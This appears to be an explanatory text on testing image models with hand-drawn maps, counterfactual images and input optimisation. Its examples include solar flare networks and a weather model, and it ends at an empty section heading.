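# Synthetic maps and counterfactual images as tests of what an image model responds to

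## What it means to test an image model with artificial inputs

An image model is a computer program that takes an image and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog or that a patch of the Sun is of the kind that produces flares. Developers train the model rather than write its rules by hand. They adjust its parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of images with known labels. The parameters then stay fixed. Anyone can run the trained model on an image and see the output, but they cannot tell from reading the parameters which features of the image the output depends on. One way to find out is to run the model on a *probe image*, an artificial input made to learn how a trained model's output depends on some feature.

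Testing a visual system with artificial images is an older idea than image models. In the 1950s, the physiologists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images on a screen while recording the activity of cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) begin *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* with that experiment and explain why ordinary photographs are a poor substitute for synthetic images. If part of a network responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could have caused the response, and the photograph needed to tell which may not exist in any collection.

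### The model as a function of an array of numbers

A trained image model is a mathematical function $f$. Its input is an array $x$ of numbers, $H$ pixels high, $W$ pixels wide and $C$ channels deep (three channels for a colour photograph, one for a grey one). Its output is a number or a short list of numbers. For example, the terrain image classifier in *Explainable GeoAI* (Hsu and Li, 2023) returns eight probabilities, one for each type of feature from crater to sand dune. Such a classifier computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many image models, including the solar and terrain models in this section, are convolutional networks. These slide small filters over the array, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a smaller array that records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Later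 layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones.

An image model's input array does not have to come from a camera. A *map input* is an image in which each pixel holds the value of a physical or geographic quantity at a place. Bhattacharjee, Alshehhi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised convolutional neural networks for classification of flaring and nonflaring active regions*, trained networks on magnetograms, which are maps of the magnetic field at the Sun's surface. Each pixel holds a field strength in gauss, positive for one direction of the field and negative for the other. The network returns a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the mapped region is one that produces large flares, and 0.5 is the threshold between the two classes.

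A magnetogram differs from a photograph in three ways that matter for testing. First, zero means black in an ordinary 8-bit photograph, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, but in a magnetogram it is the middle of the scale and means no magnetic field. Filling a patch with zeros therefore puts a dark object into a photograph but a quiet region of the Sun into a magnetogram. Second, each magnetogram pixel covers a definite distance (0.03 degrees on the solar surface in the original magnetograms), which changes when someone resizes the map to fit the network. Third, the image a person sees can hide differences in the underlying values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues printed their magnetograms with the grey scale cut off at 500 gauss in either direction, so spots of 600 and 3,000 gauss look equally white.

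### Three questions about one output

If the network outputs 0.8 for a magnetogram, a solar physicist might want to know which pixels mattered for that output. She might instead want to know what the output would be if some feature changed, for instance if the positive and negative spots were further apart. Or she might look for the map, among all possible maps, to which the network responds most strongly.

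A *saliency map* is a picture that scores each pixel or region of one input by its importance to the model's output. A *counterfactual image* is an altered version of a given image, made to differ in one attribute or to change the model's prediction. Researchers use *input optimisation* to find the input that produces the strongest response. They hold the model fixed and change the input step by step until the output reaches a chosen value or stops rising. This method is also called activation maximisation, feature visualisation or backward optimisation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented a saliency method and an optimisation method side by side. It distinguished the saliency map, which is specific to one image, from the optimised image, which depicts the model's learned representation of a class.

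These questions can have different answers even for a model with a single pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Suppose the input is $x = 2$. The slope at that point is zero, so a saliency method that relies on the slope gives the pixel no importance at all. Yet if the pixel changes to 0 the output falls from 1 to 0, so as far as the what-if question goes the pixel decides everything. And there is no single input with the strongest response, since every value from 1 upwards ties. All of these statements about $f$ are correct. The trouble starts when someone reads one of them as the answer to another question.

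The questions do depend on each other, though. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause. A saliency method therefore involves an implicit what-if question, and it needs something to represent the absence of a pixel. Much of the difference between the methods comes from what they use for this.

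### How the main saliency methods work

*Gradient saliency* considers only tiny changes to an image, so it uses no replacement value to represent a missing feature. Near a given image $x_0$, the class score is roughly linear, $S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, taken at $x_0$. Simonyan and colleagues plot the size of that derivative, $|w|$, at each pixel, taking the largest value among the channels for colour images. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used to compute derivatives during training, gives the whole map. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. For a magnetogram, the derivative has a unit (score per gauss) and a sign, but the absolute value discards the sign, so the map does not show whether a more positive field at that spot would raise or lower the score.

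*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the input $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for absence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the derivatives on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. The values for all pixels sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method accounts for the entire difference in output. In the one-pixel example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the pixel a value of 1, where the plain gradient gave 0.

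For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black baseline, because the model's output there is close to zero. The choice is harder for physical maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions unchanged, as long as the input and the baseline still represent the same temperatures. An all-zeros baseline doesn't meet this condition, because 0 °F is about −18 °C. Anyone applying the method to a temperature map therefore has to choose a baseline temperature and be able to justify it.

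*Grad-CAM* works with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and leaves individual pixels alone. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take each feature map $A^k$ and average the derivatives of the class score over its $Z$ positions, which gives the map a weight. They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

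The result has the resolution of the feature maps (14 × 14 in the networks used), and software stretches it to the size of the image. The picture contains only regions that count in favour of the class because of the cut at zero.

An *occlusion map* is a saliency map that researchers make without derivatives, by covering regions of the input in turn and recording the change in output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Hsu and Li used a black patch and recorded the original probability minus the probability with the patch at each position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set a 100 × 100 pixel square to zero in a 256 × 256 map and moved it one pixel at a time. If the square stays within the map, this takes 157 × 157 positions, or 24,649 runs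 of the model per picture, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

What an occlusion map can show depends on how researchers record the change in the network's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe recording only whether the predicted label changed, so their map would not show a patch that lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6 when covered. *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns* (2020) studies a network that predicts where active regions are about to appear on the Sun. It keeps the sign of the change, so its maps also mark regions that count against the prediction.

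All four methods date from 2013 to 2017. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion need only $f$ and, for the gradient methods, its derivatives, so they can be applied to newer kinds of network. Grad-CAM needs convolutional feature maps or a substitute for them. Deciding whether to trust any of these maps requires tests with a known right answer.

### Inputs and the training data

A model learns from its training images, so it matters how far a probe image departs from them. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training images came. For the solar network, it covers hourly magnetograms of active regions within 45 degrees of the Sun's central meridian, taken between May 2010 and September 2015. An *off-distribution* input is one that is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. One example is a magnetogram with two perfectly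 round discs, each with a uniform field of exactly 2,000 gauss, since real active regions are ragged and uneven.

The *data manifold* is a looser idea. It is the small part of the space of all possible images in which realistic images lie. A magnetogram of 256 × 256 pixels is a list of 65,536 numbers, or one point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Almost every point in that space is noise, so a computer could fill in pixels at random for centuries without producing a sunspot. An input can be on the manifold and still off-distribution. A photograph of a cow on a beach is realistic, but if nearly all the cows in the training set stood on grass, the training distribution gives it almost no probability.

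An *adversarial example* is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the model's output changes greatly. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after such a change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it by the distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ between the original and the altered array, which must be very small. One explanation, reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is that the change pushes the image off the data manifold.

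In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ask for a change too small for the sensor or the storage format to register. This is a better standard for map inputs than "people see no difference", because what people see depends on the colour scale. It would also make sense for a magnetogram, where it means a change below the noise of the instrument.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model was meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, the network scored reasonably well this way.

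Ordinary testing does not reveal when a network relies on a shortcut, as a toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues shows. A network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons always appear at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all classify every image correctly. No number of new test images from the same distribution can separate these rules, but a star at the top left can separate the position rule from the shape rule. An image that exposes a shortcut must therefore break some pattern that held throughout training, which makes it off-distribution in at least that respect. Outputs for off-distribution images are hard to interpret because training did little to constrain them, so a probe image should ideally break only the pattern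 under test.

### Three ways to make a probe image

Drawing by hand gives the most control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew two discs of uniform field, one positive and one negative, on an otherwise empty magnetogram, and varied the radius, the field strength and the left-right order of the signs. *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* (2022) generates its two-spot maps from a published formula with an adjustable strength, separation and tilt against the solar equator. Researchers who draw the images know exactly how they differ and can plot the output against radius or tilt. However, drawn images are less realistic, and because researchers must guess which features matter, they can't test features they haven't thought of.

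Optimisation against the model needs no such guess. The procedure starts from some array, computes the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every pixel, and takes a small step uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The method repeatedly uses derivatives to change the image while the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas training uses the same derivatives to change the parameters. Simonyan and colleagues began with an all-zero image and maximised $S_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, where $S_c(x)$ is the raw score for class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the probability because an optimiser can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues explain that without penalties of this kind, an optimiser tends to produce high-frequency noise that no person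 can recognise, and one that starts from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example.

The remaining way to make the image is with a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic images from a short code. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator $G$ that turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. The optimiser searches for a code $h$ that makes $f(G(h))$ large, instead of changing the pixels directly, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. To make a counterfactual image, a researcher finds the code for a given photograph, shifts it in the direction that corresponds to one attribute, and runs the generator on the new code. Generated images stay nearer to the data manifold than drawn ones. But if two attributes usually occurred together in the generator's training data, shifting one may also change the other.

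It is hard to tell whether a probe image has revealed what a model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues found that when an explanation looked wrong, they could not say whether the altered image was too unnatural, the model was misbehaving or the explanation method was at fault, so they argued from axioms instead of scoring methods empirically. Other researchers have kept to experiments. Some vary one drawn feature and observe the output. Some train a model to depend on a *planted feature*, which they choose themselves so that they know the right explanation in advance. Selvaraju and colleagues gave people heat maps and checked whether these helped them pick the better of two networks. Other researchers audit models built for real tasks, where nobody knows the right explanation in advance and a finding has to hold up on new data.

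## Controlled experiments with maps and pictures designed by hand

An active region is a patch of strong magnetic field on the Sun, usually with a positive part and a negative part. Two discs on an empty magnetogram make a crude model of one, fully described by the radius, the field strength and which sign is on the left. This makes active regions convenient for hand-drawn probe images. In the best-documented case, the drawings exposed a fault that neither statistics on real maps nor occlusion maps had revealed.

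### A network that separates flaring regions from quiet ones

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to know how the magnetic field of an active region changes in the days around a flare. Astronomers class flares by their peak X-ray brightness, and the two strongest classes are M and X. The team labelled a region as flaring if it produced at least one M or X flare while it crossed the visible side of the Sun, and as nonflaring otherwise. Every hourly map of a region carried that region's label, even on days without a flare. They used 161 flaring and 696 nonflaring regions for training and validation, and a later set of 20 flaring and 191 nonflaring regions for the final test.

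With so few flaring regions, plain accuracy is a poor measure. A program that always answered "nonflaring" would be right about 191 of the 211 test regions. Flare researchers therefore use the *true skill statistic*,

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} - \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The first fraction is the share of flaring maps that the network labels correctly (TP counts these and FN the ones it misses). The second is the share of nonflaring maps that it wrongly labels as flaring (FP counts these false alarms and TN the correct rejections). A perfect network scores 1, and a network that guesses randomly or always gives the same answer scores 0.

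The maps vary widely in size because larger active regions need larger maps, but the network accepts only one size. The team stretched or squeezed every map to the same square by interpolation. At 128 × 128 pixels, a simple network with two convolutional layers reached a TSS of 0.33, and a more complex one that applies filters of several sizes side by side reached 0.45. At 256 × 256 pixels, the complex network reached 0.51. Its two scores have error bars of 0.07 and 0.06, so the gain from the larger maps is no bigger than the variation between training runs. On the later test set, the network correctly classified 63% of the flaring maps and 89% of the nonflaring ones, for a TSS of 0.52.

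Before training, the team saw two risks in resizing the maps. The area of a region is one of the best known predictors of flares, and resizing removes it from the input. A seven-pixel-wide filter also covers a different distance on the Sun in each resized map, so the network can't easily learn that structures of a certain physical size matter. The team resized the maps anyway and planned to check the effect afterwards with drawn maps.

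### What the real maps suggested

Before drawing any maps, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted real maps into ten groups by the network's output, from 0 to 1. For each group they computed the average total unsigned flux, which is the field strength added up over the area of the map, ignoring the sign. This average rose steadily with the output for both flaring and nonflaring regions. They also compared the network with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that received only the area and total flux of each region. The support vector machine recognised flaring regions about as well as the network did. They concluded from this that the network mostly measures how much magnetic field there is.

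In each flaring region for which they displayed an occlusion map, the most sensitive area lay between the positive and the negative field. Solar physicists call the boundary there the *polarity inversion line*, and earlier research had linked strong fields near it to flares. The maps could be evidence that the network had discovered the same link.

However, a network that only adds up flux can produce the same picture. Suppose that a network labels a map as flaring whenever the total flux exceeds a threshold, and that a map contains two small spots, 60 pixels apart, each of which exceeds the threshold alone. The label changes only when the team's covering square, which was 100 pixels wide, hides both spots. As the square slides along the line through them, this happens over a stretch of about 40 pixels. The team gave each pixel the average change over all the squares that covered it. About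 40 in every 100 squares change the label, whether the pixel they cover is a spot or an empty pixel between the spots, and this share falls only outside the pair. So the occlusion map would highlight the whole stretch between the polarities, although this network has no filter for boundaries.

That calculation means that the occlusion maps can't show which of the two readings is correct, at least for compact regions. It doesn't prove that the team's network ignores the inversion line, because it applies only when one square can hide both spots, and the team reports the same highlighted area however far apart the polarities are. *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* criticises the maps on similar grounds, arguing that a square big enough to change the output usually covers everything informative.

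### Two discs on an empty map

For the drawn maps, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose a frame of 768 × 427 pixels, which covers 23 by 12.8 degrees of the solar surface and is typical of the training data. Resizing it to 256 × 256 makes each pixel 0.09 degrees wide and 0.05 degrees high, so the network receives round discs as upright ovals. A disc with a radius of 12.5 megametres (Mm, thousands of kilometres) becomes about 23 pixels wide and 41 pixels high.

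With a field of 2,000 gauss in each disc and the negative disc on the left, the output oddly peaks at two radii, reaching about 0.5 at 3.5 Mm and about 0.8 at 12.5 Mm. It drops rapidly beyond about 20 Mm. Stronger fields give higher outputs, and for discs with a radius of 12.5 Mm, the output approaches 1 above 3,000 gauss.

The rise with field strength and, up to a point, with size is consistent with the network measuring total flux, but the drop at large radii is not. Flux grows with the square of the radius, so a pair of 20 Mm discs has more than two and a half times the flux of a pair of 12.5 Mm discs. The network may have learned something about the size of spots, or its training data may have included no uniform discs that large, so that nothing in training determined its output for them.

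### The dependence on the frame

The team then kept the discs the same and changed the size of the empty map around them. The peaks moved, although the extra area contains no magnetic field and should make no difference. The high peak shifted to larger radii on wider maps, and the low peak did so on taller maps. The model's output for a pair of discs with a given radius therefore depends on how much quiet Sun surrounds them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this an artefact of the resizing. It had not shown up in the scores, the flux statistics or the occlusion maps.

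They also found that the radius at the high peak, divided by the radius at the low peak, is about twice the map's ratio of width to height. From this they concluded that the network learns to infer the resolution of its input. This would help it predict flares, because a coarse resolution means the original map was large, so the active region was large and had a higher chance of flares. Such a shortcut would bring back the information about area that resizing was supposed to have removed.

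The ratio has a simpler explanation, though. Suppose the high peak occurs whenever a disc has a certain width in pixels, and the low peak whenever it has a certain height in pixels. Write $a$ for that half-width, $b$ for that half-height, and $W$ and $H$ for the width and height of the original map. After resizing, the size of a pixel is proportional to $W$ across and to $H$ up, so

$$\frac{R_{\text{high}}}{R_{\text{low}}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{W}{H}.$$

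For the 768 × 427 map, a radius of 12.5 Mm is a half-width of 11.4 pixels and a radius of 3.5 Mm is a half-height of 5.8 pixels, so $a/b$ is about 2, the factor the team found. Any network that responds to shapes of a fixed size in pixels would behave like this, even if it had learned nothing about resolution. The artefact is real in either case, because the network still gives different outputs for the same magnetic field. The drawn maps don't show whether the network uses the frame size to predict flares or whether the frame size merely introduces errors into its predictions.

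Bhattacharjee and colleagues expected the same artefact in other flare networks trained on resized maps. Their own network is outdated as a forecasting tool, but resizing is still in use. *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* also squeezed all maps into squares of 128 × 128 pixels, partly out of concern that padding them with zeros might introduce artificial signals. In *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead add zeros until each map is square, then resize it to 512 × 512. This keeps round spots round, but their size in pixels still depends on the size of the map. Zheng, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect what their network learns, and leave testing it to future work. It could be tested as in 2020, by drawing two discs, enlarging the empty map around them and checking whether the output changes.

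### Which sign is on the left

In the drawn maps, the same two discs produced a higher output when the negative one was on the left than when the positive one was. A single negative disc also scored higher than a single positive one. There is no reason for either difference to affect flares, since swapping every sign on the Sun would leave the stored energy the same.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that the bias revealed by the drawings came from the training data. According to Hale's law, active regions in one solar hemisphere tend to have the same sign in front as the Sun rotates, while regions in the other hemisphere tend to have the opposite sign. The training set contained 25% more maps from the south than from the north, so one order of signs was more common. When the researchers reversed the sign of every training map and retrained the network, its preference also reversed,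 which showed that the bias came from the training data.

They then removed the imbalance by reversing the signs of the southern maps and turning them upside down. The second step was needed because regions also tilt in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. A network trained on the corrected maps reached the same TSS of about 0.5. This doesn't contradict the evidence from the drawn maps that sign order played a role in the original network. Retraining measures how well a network can do without a piece of information, not whether an earlier network trained with that information relied on it.

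The team trained ten networks on different random selections of the active regions. The networks' skill scores differed by only about 0.06, but their outputs for the same drawn discs differed by about 0.4. Networks with similar skill can thus respond very differently to the same artificial map, so the position of a peak in one network's curve reflects that network and not necessarily how flares behave.

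### Small, intense fields before a region emerges

*Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns* uses maps that are all 85 × 85 pixels, with each pixel covering 1.4 Mm, so resizing is not a factor. The network predicts whether an active region is about to appear in the mapped area. With maps from three hours before emergence, it reaches a TSS of about 0.85, compared with about 0.65 for a rule based on total flux alone.

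The drawn maps again contain two uniform discs, with fields of 10, 100 or 1,000 gauss. The researchers used a version of the network in which they had cut the last convolutional layer from 256 filters to four, which barely affected the score. At 10 gauss the output stayed near 0.2. At 100 gauss it peaked at about 0.9 for a radius of 15 Mm. At 1,000 gauss it levelled off. For both stronger fields, the output fell sharply to 0 beyond a radius of about 30 Mm. The researchers concluded that the network associates small, intense fields with emergence.

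The published flux statistics allow a rough check of whether such fields occur in the real maps. Two discs of radius $r$ and field $B$ have a total unsigned flux of $2\pi r^2 B$. For a radius of 15 Mm and a field of 100 gauss, this is $14 \times 10^{20}$ maxwells (a maxwell is one gauss over one square centimetre). For real maps from just before an emergence, the network's average output exceeds 0.5 when the flux is between about $5 \times 10^{20}$ and $20 \times 10^{20}$ maxwells. The following table gives the radii at which the flux of the drawn discs falls in that range.

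| Field in each disc | Radii with a realistic flux | Output for the drawn discs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gauss | 28 to 56 Mm | about 0.2 throughout |
| 100 gauss | 9 to 18 Mm | peak of about 0.9 at 15 Mm, falling to 0 beyond about 30 Mm |
| 1,000 gauss | 3 to 6 Mm | levels off, then falls to 0 beyond about 30 Mm |

The peak at 100 gauss thus lies inside the range of the data, but a network that responded most strongly to a medium amount of flux, whatever the disc's size, would peak there as well. The low output at 10 gauss doesn't show that the network responds to size either, because a disc that weak has to be almost too large for the 119 Mm wide map before it reaches a realistic flux.

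The evidence that size matters in its own right comes from comparing pairs of discs at 100 and 1,000 gauss. The output falls at the same radius, 30 Mm, in both cases, although the flux differs by a factor of ten. But at that radius even the weaker pair has a flux of $57 \times 10^{20}$ maxwells, while the researchers' statistics only cover fluxes up to $25 \times 10^{20}$, and the two discs side by side span the entire map. The researchers regard the cut-off as partly an artefact of the network's design, because it grew to about 40 Mm with six layers and fell to about 25 Mm with more. So the claim about small and intense fields is plausible for discs of moderate strength, but the part about size depends on maps unlike any in the network's training data.

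It is also unclear whether the network needs two polarities. The researchers trained another network on maps with every value made positive, and its TSS of 0.88 was about as good as the original's. As with the flare network, the sign therefore isn't necessary for the task. To find out whether the original network used the sign, someone would have to give it pairs of discs with the same sign and pairs with opposite signs, then compare the outputs.

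### Drawn maps as a check on saliency methods

If researchers know exactly what is in a map, they can also use it to compare saliency methods. *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* does this with a smoother model of an active region than two discs. Its formula for an untilted pair centred on the origin is

$$B = -\frac{B_0\,\phi}{\rho}\; e^{-(\phi^2 + 2\lambda^2)/(a^2\rho^2)},$$

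where $\phi$ is the longitude, $\lambda$ is the latitude, $B_0$ sets the strength, $\rho$ the separation of the polarities, and $a$ is a constant of 0.56. The field is zero along the middle, where $\phi = 0$. It is negative on one side and positive on the other, and fades out smoothly in all directions. The researchers applied several saliency methods to examples that their network classified as about to flare.

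The methods disagreed. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the rule for passing derivatives backwards through the network, highlighted both spots and gave each the correct sign. Integrated gradients concentrated on the centres of the spots and gave more credit to the negative one. DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference image, gave similar results. Grad-CAM seemed to avoid the spots, highlighting the background and sometimes the inversion line.

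Guided Backpropagation's close resemblance to the drawing may not count in its favor, though anyone judging these pictures by eye would probably choose it for that reason. The researchers cite evidence that the method behaves much like an edge detector and is insensitive to the network's decisions, so it could outline two spots without any information about what the network does with them. The drawing shows where the field is but not which parts of it the network uses, so researchers can use it to show that the methods conflict, but they need a network with a planted feature to determine which method is right.

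Saliency maps alone can't explain the extra credit given to the negative spot. It could come from the method or from a bias in the network towards one sign, like the bias that drawn discs revealed in the flare network of 2020. Reversing the signs in the drawing and running the network again would help to tell these explanations apart.

Saliency maps of real regions uncovered a fault that the drawings would have missed. Near the edge of the visible Sun, a magnetogram can show the wrong sign where the field is strongly inclined, which creates a false inversion line. Integrated gradients showed that such a line pushed the network towards predicting a flare. The researchers recognised the error because they knew the instrument. Their drawings contained only pairs of spots without false lines, so varying the strength, separation or tilt would not have exposed it.

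### Local disturbances in a weather model

In the solar studies, nobody knew what the output for two discs should be, but meteorologists know from theory and decades of simulations how the atmosphere reacts to many simple disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, used this knowledge to test Pangu-Weather, a neural network that takes maps of the global atmosphere and returns the same maps for a later time. The maps contain the heights of 13 pressure levels, the temperature, humidity and wind at each level, and four surface quantities. Its developers trained Pangu-Weather on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and its forecasts rival those of physics-based models.

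Good forecasts alone don't show whether the network has learned how air moves or only which weather patterns tend to follow others. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance can spread only at certain speeds. Nothing in the network's training imposed those limits, so Hakim and Masanam expected a change in one place to immediately cause changes all over the globe in its forecasts.

They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data. Left alone, the network would move away from this average, so at each step they subtracted the change that it makes to the average itself:

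$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f .$$

Here $N$ is the network, $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere, and $f$ is an optional forcing added at every step. If the run starts at $\bar{x}$ and $f$ is zero, the state never changes, so any change is a response to a different starting state or to $f$. The correction also hides any error in how the network treats the average state, so the experiments test the network's responses but not the climate it would produce on its own.

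In the first experiment, they warmed the air over a region of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day. After five days the response was still small and mostly close to the heating. Over the next two weeks a chain of high- and low-pressure areas grew towards higher latitudes, more strongly in the winter hemisphere. Near the heating, the winds formed a pattern that theorists had derived for this kind of heating around 1970 and 1980.

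For the second, they placed an upper-level trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific. Within two days, a surface storm developed to the east of the trough, as forecasters would expect, and smaller storms later formed behind it. When they repeated the run with summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and the small ones didn't appear.

The third experiment was the least natural. It lowered the height of one pressure level by up to 100 metres in one area and left everything else unchanged, including the wind. Outside the tropics, wind normally blows along the contours of such a low. If the air beside the low is at rest, it soon begins to flow inwards, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it circles the low. The network's output followed this sequence. After one hour, the wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had doubled in speed and turned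 clockwise, and after six hours it ran nearly parallel to the contours. Meanwhile, the low's depth shrank from 100 to 58 metres. When the experiment was repeated at the equator, where the effect of the rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

The last experiment started with a weak low in the subtropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals faded, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes and followed the usual curved track to the northwest. With the humidity set to zero, even a strong low decayed. The network had learned to make hurricane growth depend on moisture, although it has no equation for the heat that condensing water releases.

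The feared global response did not appear in any of the four cases, but the tests differ in how strongly they support the idea that the network learned physics. For the Pacific trough and the Atlantic low, Hakim and Masanam built the disturbance from statistics of the training data, so that temperature, wind and pressure had values that usually occur together. A network that had only memorised the typical course of such systems could pass these two tests. Memorisation would help less with the low that has no wind around it, because the training data are unlikely to have included one, yet the response had the right direction and about the right timing. The dry hurricane is similarly unlike real weather, though the rule that hurricanes need moisture is simpler to learn.

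The comparison with theory is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam did not run their four experiments in a physics-based model, so they can't say whether the strengths and speeds are correct in detail. They also chose the experiments by their own judgement. They found sudden jumps where they switched between the separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather for different time steps. The results concern one early model of its kind, so newer ones need their own tests.

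### Features that change together

A drawn map lets researchers change one number and keep the others fixed, but changing one number in a formula can change several features of the image. In the smooth model of an active region, the constant $a$ ties the size of the spots to their separation. The strongest field lies at a distance of $a\rho/\sqrt{2}$ from the middle, and its value is about $0.24\,B_0$ whatever $\rho$ is. If someone doubles $\rho$ to move the spots apart, each spot also doubles in width and height, and the total flux quadruples. A higher output could then be due to any of these changes.

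Uniform discs have a milder form of the same problem, since a larger radius increases both the flux and the length of the edge. Weakening the field as the radius grows keeps the flux constant. For example, two discs of 12.5 Mm at 2,000 gauss have the same flux as two discs of 17.7 Mm at 1,000 gauss. If the network responds only to flux, its outputs for the two pairs should agree. If they differ, it responds to something else as well. In the toy problem of Geirhos and colleagues, a star placed in a moon's corner separates shape from position in the same way.

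Which comparisons to draw depends on what the researchers already suspect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the effect of the frame because they had worried about resizing from the start. Studies of real maps are a good source of such suspicions. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, used Grad-CAM to find the areas that raise their network's output, and then counted the pixels of strong positive field, $N_p$, and of strong negative field, $N_n$, within them. Their index of imbalance is

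$$\mathrm{PII} = \frac{|N_p - N_n|}{N_p + N_n},$$

which is 0 for equal areas and 1 for a single polarity. In flaring regions it most often came out near 0.33, meaning that one polarity covered about twice the area of the other. They take this as a sign that the network has learned to associate complex mixtures of polarities with flares.

The network may have learned to respond to the imbalance in area between the two magnetic signs, but regions that flare may simply tend to have this imbalance, whatever the network looks at. Hand-drawn maps could distinguish these explanations. Each map would show two discs of opposite sign, with the total flux and the frame held fixed, and only the division of area between the signs would vary, from equal discs to a single one. The network's input has four channels for different components of the magnetic field, so the drawings would have to include a consistent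 field in each of them. If the output doesn't change with the division, the index describes the regions that flare rather than what the network responds to. If the output peaks where one disc has twice the area of the other, that would support the paper's interpretation in a way heat maps alone can't, at least for regions as simple as two discs.

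## Inputs computed from the model by optimisation

Input optimisation can reveal features that no researcher thought to draw, but it can also produce patterns that raise the model's output and do not occur in real data. Much of the technical work on the method has aimed to prevent these patterns.

### The procedure

The simplest form of input optimisation changes the input to make the model's output as high as possible. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, describe a version for map inputs that aims for a chosen output, such as a probability of 100% for one class. At each step they run the model on the current input and compute the loss, which measures how far the output is from the target. They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and stop when it no longer falls. The same procedure works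 for photographs.

For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the target class's probability. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

The optimisation can start from random noise, all zeros or a real sample. Noise and zeros are useful for finding what the model responds to in general, while a real sample is useful for finding what would have to change in that image for the output to be different.

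Researchers who want the strongest response, and have no particular target value in mind, maximise

$$J(x) = f(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where the penalty $R(x)$ is large for arrays that they consider implausible, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

### Two pixels worked by hand

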